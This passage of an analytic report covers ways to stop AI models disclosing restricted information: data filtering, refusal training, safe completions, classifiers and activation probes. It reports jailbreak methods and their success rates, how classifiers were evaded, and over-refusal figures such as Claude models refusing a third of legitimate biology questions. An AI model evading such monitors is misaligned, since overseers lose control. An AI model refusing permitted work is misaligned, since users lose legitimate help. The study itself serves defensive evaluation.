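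Filtering may still make other safeguards work better. Rathi and Radford point out that a model with no knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length before answering, which gives a classifier much more text to inspect than a fluent one-line reply would.

### Facts that follow from permitted science

Even after a forbidden fact is removed, a model can sometimes work it out from things it is allowed to know, without being given a document that contains it. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model knows what a cat is and what "big", "striped" and "gallops" mean. A tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. If a developer removes every mention of tigers, the model can still reason about a big striped cat when a user describes one. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove "striped", and then the model could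 no longer recognise a zebra.

High-school chemistry is like "striped" in that it is part of the knowledge behind explosives but also part of many harmless answers. The wider the filter, the less the model can infer and the less useful it is to students. Chen and colleagues saw the beginning of this in their experiments, when an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

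The protein study gives mixed evidence on how much real models infer in this way. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest filtered model only on data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, and it closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one prediction task about viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. But when they filtered out only some families of viruses, a mid-sized model became worse mainly on those families, so it had relied more on direct examples than on general principles.

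Larger language models reason far better than these protein models, and they can already find software flaws without examples. GPT-6 Astra found browser flaws that no document described. Removing every advisory about Log4Shell from such a model's training data would probably not stop it from finding the flaw in Log4j's source code, and few people would pay for a model with no knowledge of programming.

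### Where removal still helps

Removal does the most good when a model runs without a search tool and its users don't already have the documents. One example is a small open-weight model on a laptop with no internet connection. Its developer can't rely on a classifier or an account check, so the main protection left is that the model never learned the information. A determined user who has the text can retrain the model on it for less than $100, but a casual user won't.

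Filtering training data also helps a government that wants to keep an event out of public awareness. *Position* (2026), which warns that alignment methods can serve censors, notes that information missing from training returns only if someone later trains the model on it or supplies it in the prompt. People seldom paste in documents about events they have never heard of, and a model without the information gives no refusal that might make them curious. The paper adds that a censor who filters or manipulates public data can also affect other developers' models without their knowledge. The public would find such restrictions hard to detect, which is a reason to require developers to disclose what they filter.

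Removal also matters for copyrighted text if the Munich court's finding about the copy in the parameters stands. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes deleting duplicate and near-duplicate passages before training to reduce memorisation. This should help with lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites, although one copy of each song stays in the training data. Removal can't protect the travel company's discount rules, because they reach the model through its prompt rather than its training data.

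A company that runs its own model can remove knowledge for the public and keep it for users it trusts. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving a filtered model a database of dual-use material that it can open only for trusted users. The model's ability to use dangerous information in documents it is given, otherwise a weakness of filtering, then becomes useful. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores another approach, which confines dual-use knowledge during training to a part of the model that the developer can remove, so that one training run yields both a full version and a restricted one. This is harder to do with a model that is already trained. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a rule that only steered new learning into removable parts did not affect what the model already knew, and the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP questions after those parts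 were removed. Adding two more mechanisms reduced the knowledge that remained.

Details that few people have published are the best candidates for filtering. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter catches 99% of the documents that contain a given fact. If the fact appears in 10,000 documents, about 100 get through, and a large model may well learn it from those. If it appears in only 20, the chance that none gets through is about 82%. A search tool is also less likely to find such a rare fact, and anyone who wants to retrain the model on it has to find some of those 20 documents first.

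## Training the model to refuse or to answer in part

When a model has learned a fact despite filtering, the developer can still train it not to state that fact. This training follows the model's main training on text and can teach it to decline a request or to answer only the part the developer considers safe.

### How developers train refusals

*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review, describes the basic method. Developers show the model thousands of requests that it should not answer, and the model learns from these examples to recognise other forbidden requests.

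*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and other companies usually organise this training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, some of them refusals. Next, people or other AI models judge which of several answers to a request is best. The developer can train a "reward model" to predict these judgements, then use reinforcement learning to make the answers it scores highly more likely. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

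Examples alone may teach a model little more than which words tend to precede a refusal. If most of the refused requests contain the word "exploit", the model may also refuse a student who asks what the Log4Shell exploit did. OpenAI therefore trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about a written policy, a method it calls deliberative alignment. OpenAI gives a model a request and its rules on that subject, and tells the model to consult the rules before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers but leaves the rules out of the prompt, so the trained model has to recall them. Reinforcement learning follows as before.

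### Why the knowledge remains

None of this training rewards a model for forgetting, because a model that knows how to exploit Log4Shell and declines to explain gets the same score as one that never knew. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that researchers can suppress a model's refusals and leave its knowledge usable.

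Refusals can be shallow in another sense. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of an answer. The trained model is very likely to open with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If an answer gets past its first words without refusing, the training does much less to stop it. They worked mainly with Gemma and Llama 2, which are now old, so refusals in current models may be less shallow.

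As a hypothetical example, suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time but never stops once it has begun to answer. Anything that gets it to start answering defeats the safeguard. If the model also had a 5% chance of stopping at each sentence, it would finish a 50-sentence answer only about 8% of the time (0.95^50) once it had started.

Researchers have tried to train this sort of depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 harmful answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with ordinary training, and the models trained with the staged method also resisted attacks better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that the signal of harmful text in a model's internal state gets clearer as the text gets longer, but is easy to read only at certain markers, such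 as the one that normally opens the model's turn. An operator could insert such a marker partway through an answer and check the state there. Both methods make a refusal harder to get past, but neither removes the information from the model.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to answer in full or not at all based on the request, so the result can depend on the wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused one request for hazardous details but fully answered another that asked for the same details and sounded less malicious.

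In August 2025, OpenAI described an alternative called safe completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. This method assesses the model's answer rather than the intent behind the request. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response. If a user asks which versions of Log4j had the flaw, it should answer directly. If a user asks how attackers used the flaw, it might explain in general terms and describe how to detect an attack, but leave out working code. If a user asks it to break into a particular company's server, it should refuse, briefly explain why and suggest a legitimate alternative, such as the official patching guidance.

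During reinforcement learning, one score h rates how helpful the answer is and another score s rates how well it complies with the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The table applies this to a question about how the Log4Shell exploit works, using invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploit code | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation with some operational detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
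| General explanation and advice on patching | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores highest. A bare refusal is safe but scores very low, so training encourages the model to say something useful within the limits. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting safer alternatives, so a refusal can still score well when no direct answer is acceptable.

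OpenAI also changed the policy that defines a safe answer. Its older rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse anything that sought, or closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer provides "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting count towards this, but a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work does not. If users state that they intend harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

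This threshold is close to uplift, but the reward models receive only the request and the final answer, not what a search engine would have returned. Whoever writes the policy has to account for that baseline by deciding in advance what counts as common knowledge.

### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5, also differ in many other ways, so comparing them shows less about the training method.

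In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled pair were equally safe, but the model with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its counterpart in production also made milder mistakes. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers in this test, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. (These are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers.)

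OpenAI also paid people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts without showing them its policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins.

The evidence that dual-use answers improved is fairly good, although it comes from the company that sells the models, and AI did much of the grading. The gain of more than a full point in helpfulness on malicious requests in the controlled pair is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and an answer with safety education 2. Adding a sentence of advice to a refusal therefore raises the score almost automatically.

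The prompts also came from ordinary use, so the study doesn't measure what a determined user could get. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged parts of the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts involved.

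### Where a partial answer works

Safe completions suit dual-use public information because they roughly separate what a user could look up, such as CISA's account of Log4Shell, from what the system would add, such as working code or help with a failed attack. A flat refusal withholds both. The separation is only rough because some operational details can also be found by searching, and GLM-5.3 can write some exploits.

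False refusals can be very common. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. These refusals came from each provider's system, so training may not account for all of them. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working on a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug developers rely on the answers.

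Some outside evidence suggests that OpenAI's newer models refuse less. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the study's prompts between July and September 2025, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. Safe completions may be part of the reason, but the two models differ in other ways, and most social questions have little to do with weapons.

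Developers can also make refusals more useful without answering more requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the same refusal boundary but steers the model towards explaining the refusal and offering constructive alternatives. A hospital pharmacist who learns why the model refused a question can at least rephrase it or look elsewhere, but the explanation also helps any other user do the same.

Partial answers work less well for other kinds of restricted information. A chatbot that withholds a woman's address but names her street has disclosed most of what a violent former partner needs. A competitor may want only a general summary of the travel company's discount rules. Partial answers work better for song lyrics, because the model can describe a song without reproducing its words.

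### Chinese models and well-known history

Chinese companies have to restrict facts that are common knowledge in most of the world, so their models are a large natural test of whether training can make a model withhold such facts.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious or less capable. Pan and Xu warn that they can't prove regulation was the cause. (The 95% refusal rate in China's standard isn't comparable, since companies write the questions for that test themselves.)

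The restriction included inaccurate and incomplete answers as well as refusals. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. Some answers disputed the question and others left out the main point. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

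A false answer may serve a censor better than a refusal, because users can infer from a refusal that there is something to look for. Most other operators should prefer a refusal for the same reason. A security tester who can't get an exploit needs to know that the model is withholding it. A model trained to invent facts about a private person may also defame them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested which political requests trigger the restriction. They gave ten models the same requests, changing only whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional country. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity took place in China. Whether a request would help people organise affected their refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they refused even some requests to organise peaceful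 support for the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

However, the models applied the restriction too broadly, refusing some plain criticism that had little to do with organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies have a reason to refuse too much, because they face penalties for leaving forbidden content available.

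### How refusals change with language

Switching from Chinese to English doesn't reliably avoid a refusal. All the models in Pan and Xu's study refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* lists the persecution of intellectuals among the subjects that DeepSeek refused to discuss in both languages.

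The pattern is less consistent for questions about politicians. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT models refused more often in Chinese. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Some of these refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the politician, so they were not censorship.

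Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were more likely to deflect in Chinese, changing the subject instead of openly refusing. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem more open in Chinese than they are. A company that tests its own restriction in several languages should record whether the user got the information and, if not, what the user got instead.

Liu and colleagues also found the extra refusals about China in open-weight models, so a company abroad that builds on one of these models may adopt some of the restriction without choosing to. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it evaluated, and warns that this censorship could extend information controls meant for people in China to Chinese speakers elsewhere.

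### How much the censored models still know

A model's wrong answer about Tiananmen Square could come from ignorance, because, as Pan and Xu note, decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese text that models learn from. Casademunt and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They wrote 90 questions on 12 censored topics and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that correct answers should contain, which another model then checked.

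They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as produced if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. A small Qwen3 model initially produced 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, which had nothing to do with China, it produced 73%. Because the new training data contained none of the facts, the model must already have contained them. Training on an ordinary set of chat examples also made answers more truthful, so a company could accidentally weaken the censorship when it adapts such a model for customer service.

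Larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, also gave much more accurate answers with techniques that needed no retraining. No technique removed every false statement. The censored models could also judge nearly as well as an uncensored model whether their own answers were false, which is further evidence that the training had left their knowledge intact.

The 26% may overstate how much an ordinary user would get, because Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, and pooled ten answers. Even so, the results suggest that training mostly makes well-known facts inconvenient to obtain. Liu and colleagues note that this can be enough for a censor, but it isn't enough for an operator that needs to keep the information from every user.

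### What determined users get past

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The headline gave success rates of up to 88%. These figures seem to come from separate tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the five-turn result, while 88% matches the worst score in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), an earlier Cisco report on 15 closed models. Cisco sells AI security products and so gains when customers distrust built-in safeguards, although some models did fairly well in its report.

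Conley and Chang made about 2,000 single-prompt attempts on each model and nearly 7,000 attempts in total over longer conversations. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on six of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
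| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |

The other Claude models and the smaller GPT-5.4 models also did comparatively well in longer conversations, with attacks succeeding between 12% and 17% of the time. But even an 11% success rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 69% of the time. Nova 2 Lite's low figure is misleading because a determined user could stick to single prompts, which worked a third of the time.

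Switching on reasoning halved the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in longer conversations, so a company that turns reasoning off to save money may also weaken the model's refusals. Perhaps reasoning before answering makes a model more likely to detect where a conversation is heading.

These rates don't measure uplift and may not match what users of finished products would get. Cisco chose difficult prompts, tested the models without the filters those products add, and included hate speech and profanity as well as dangerous information. Across all 15 models, 41% of 75 attempts to extract hidden instructions succeeded, so the travel company needs more than a trained refusal to protect its discount rules.

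Cisco had earlier tested open-weight models. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports that the success rate of attacks in longer conversations ranged from about 26% for Google's model to 93% for Mistral's. Rates vary so much within both groups that an operator choosing a model to build on should test the particular model in the configuration it will use.

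The New York Times article also reported that Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems. The November 2025 version of their paper, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), covers 25 models. Poems the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and prompts they converted into verse automatically succeeded about 43% of the time. Some companies' models failed more than 90% of the time, so others must have done much better than average. The technique worked for requests about weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which suggests a general weakness in how models learn to recognise forbidden requests.

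Companies don't always close a gap when they learn of it. The Spokesman-Review describes one that let users direct Claude to attack a computer network. The security firm LayerX reported it to Anthropic, and it was still open weeks later. Closing it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

Newer systems can be much harder to break. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI reports testing four leading models against chemical, biological and cyber misuse under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for under $300 each. Trained refusals probably explain only part of the first two models' resistance, because Anthropic and OpenAI also run separate checks on sensitive requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told The New York Times that bypassing one of the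 company's layers of protection "doesn't bypass the others."

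## Filtering requests and answers

An operator can also check the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out, however the model was trained. The simplest check looks for particular words. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not print the name "David Mayer". It replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Users soon found other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

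### The names ChatGPT would not print

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the halts to a hard-coded filter that cut off ChatGPT's answer before the user saw it. The names caused no trouble in the service OpenAI sells to software developers, so the underlying model could still write them. According to 404 Media, asking about "David Mayer" in roundabout ways also failed, which is consistent with a filter that checked what ChatGPT wrote as well as what the user typed.

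The list probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor who had once exposed corporate misconduct. ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual-harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Turley said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete the data ChatGPT had on him.

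Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why Faber and Zittrain were on the list. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes its director, the Harvard internet scholar Zittrain, complaining that his name turned a "loquacious companion" into something like a Windows crash screen. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls the explanations for the other names speculation too. The Ars Technica reporter replied that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. A legal threat didn't guarantee a block, since ChatGPT still answered questions about Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it removed the block.

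Hundreds or thousands of people are probably called David Mayer, and the filter affected all of them. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have ChatGPT sort a class list. Ars Technica also noted that a website owner might be able to stop ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name in the text.

Exact matching works better when the secret is the wording itself. If the travel company's hidden instructions contain a discount code, a filter can block every answer that includes the code, and hardly any customer will have an innocent reason to receive it. The filter could also catch long quotations from the instructions, much as a filter for song lyrics would. But it will miss an answer that explains the discount rules in the chatbot's own words. Techdirt considers name blocking neither sustainable nor scalable, which seems right for facts about people, since a company can't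 list every name it might have to block and every harmless use of each name.

### Written rules turned into examples

An operator that wants to block a subject, however users phrase it, needs a classifier trained on examples to recognise it. Real requests for help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Anthropic has AI models write the examples, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

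Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the classifier should allow and block. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones tends to block harmless requests about related subjects.

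A model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category in the rules. Other steps translate these, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the subject rather than one phrasing. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors and trains the classifier, itself a language model, on the whole collection to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

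The first generation had two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. The second had the harder job, because users see a chatbot's answer appear word by word, and the operator cannot take back a sentence that someone has already read. After every token, the classifier therefore estimated the probability p_t that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Leaving out a term that keeps the classifier's language skills intact, training minimised this loss:

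L = sum over positions t of BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE (binary cross-entropy) equals −log(p_t) when y is 1 and −log(1 − p_t) when y is 0, so it is small when the estimate is right and grows quickly when the classifier is confidently wrong. Because the loss is summed over every position, the classifier can lower it by recognising a harmful answer earlier.

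To choose Anthropic's thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false refusals. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations by no more than half a percentage point.

### The first generation under attack

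Before publishing, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours. None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

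Most of this protection came from the classifiers. On a sample of the testers' own prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. Adding the classifier for requests reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the one for answers reduced it to 0.5%.

But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic rebuilt it with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. In a test on machine-generated jailbreaks, the new version blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

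A public test followed in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for the first five days, but on the last two, four people got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The earlier test also revealed a failure that a better classifier would not have fixed. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic discovered a bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

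All these tests graded a jailbreak by comparing its answers with those of an unguarded model, not with what a search engine returns, so the success rates don't measure uplift. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grading had trouble separating harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on. A jailbreak counted as successful may therefore have yielded a good deal of textbook chemistry.

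### Reading the answer together with its request

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers. Some attacks produced exchanges in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Even in innocent conversation, an answer can be unclear without the question. "Yes, but change the third line" could be advice on a poem or on an exploit for Log4Shell.

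*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which the team built in stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then checks each batch of tokens in the answer in the context of that request. It needed about 50% more computing than the two earlier classifiers because a larger model now had to read every answer.

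To reduce the compute needed, they added a lighter classifier in front. It checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the heavier one, which makes the decision. The first classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra compute, and the user never notices it. The lighter classifier used roughly a third as much compute as the heavier one and passed on roughly a tenth of the traffic, so the pair used about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the heavier one on everything. Newer models and better engineering saved even more. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which a fast first check determines only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

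In that version the first check still accounted for about three quarters of the total cost, so they looked for something cheaper.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

The guarded model already produces activations for every token, the lists of numbers that unlearning methods such as RMU try to scramble. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input, so it doesn't have to process the text again. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

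z_t = w · a_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t)

Here a_t contains the activations at token t from all the model's layers, w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe would take about 377,000 calculations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

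Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first was to average the score z_t over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. The second was to weight each position's contribution to the loss in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is now the averaged score. The first generation's loss applied the label "harmful" to every position in a harmful answer, so an answer that began harmlessly and ended badly trained the classifier to flag harmless beginnings. With the new weights, positions with low scores count for almost nothing, and confident false alarms are heavily penalised.

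A probe trained this way stopped nearly as many attacks in a set of recorded jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The decision there depends on a weighted average of both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1% in computing.

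Probes have at least two drawbacks. The probe Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and scientists already get most of the false refusals. A probe also needs the model's activations, which a company renting a model over the internet normally can't see, so the travel company can only have a probe if its supplier provides one.

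### What the red-teaming figures can support

Cunningham and colleagues tested each of the four designs with a bounty programme. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The table shows their results, with computing use relative to the old design.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per million queries | Ordinary queries refused | Computing |
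|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system. The old design had four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find.

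The cost clearly fell, but the security ranking is based on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as weak as the old one, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps. The table does not show that the final system is more secure than the two before it.

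Even the pooled comparison is confounded, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series, and the designs guarded different models. The number of queries is also an odd measure of effort, since one patient tester may send thousands while working on a single idea. The tests were the developer's own, and AI models did the grading.

The attacker's skill and tools matter at least as much. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the third design, which runs a check that uses little compute followed by one that uses more. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours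 therefore shows what a few hundred bounty hunters are likely to manage, but it is weak evidence about a well-equipped specialist team. The one serious vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which is less than a working week for a determined user.

That might still be plenty of protection for help that people can't get elsewhere. A week of skilled work will deter most people, and an operator that notices the attempts can use that time to respond.

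### Answers that get worse on the way out

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. When the researchers asked the questions using two attacks that could evade the old classifiers, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

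Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. On these questions, someone using the first attack would have done little better than guessing. A weaker model that answers directly could easily be more useful, and many open-weight models are available as of late 2026.

This loss belongs in any estimate of what a restriction withholds. A test that records only whether the system answered will overstate the uplift that a jailbreak provides. The loss also hurts novices more than experts, because novices can seldom tell which answers are wrong. (The participants in Anthropic's public test had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.)

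An operator shouldn't rely on this loss, though. The two attacks differed by 17 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that attackers could probably find others that do less damage. The loss also matters less for short, well-known facts, because a person who extracts a date or an address can often check it with one search.

### When nearly every block is false

A classifier that wrongly stops one harmless exchange in two thousand sounds very accurate. Suppose, however, that a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges and that ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (The ten is an invented figure, since nobody publishes the real one.) If the classifier blocks 0.38% of exchanges, it blocks 38,000. If it blocks 0.05%, it blocks 5,000. Even if all ten real attempts are among them, the results are:

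at 0.38%: 10 / 38,000 = 0.03% of blocks are correct

at 0.05%: 10 / 5,000 = 0.2% of blocks are correct

The better classifier wrongly blocks 33,000 fewer harmless exchanges, but 4,990 of its 5,000 blocks are still mistakes. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only ten harmless exchanges in 10 million. No published system comes close to that rate. One block is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm, and an operator that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly punish harmless users, such as students and nurses.

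This happens because real attempts are rare, so the result is different for restrictions that people often try to get around. Plenty of people try to make a shop's chatbot reveal its instructions, if only for fun. If one exchange in a hundred with the travel company's bot is such an attempt, 10 million exchanges contain 100,000 of them. A classifier no better than the earlier one, which catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly stops 0.05% of the other exchanges, makes 95,000 correct blocks and about 5,000 false ones, so 95% of its blocks are right.

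The two percentages in the first example come from Anthropic, which presents them as the old and new refusal rates and calls the change an 87% drop. That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was estimated from only 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their tests, it refused 0.073% of production queries. The final system's 0.05% is about a third lower than that. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

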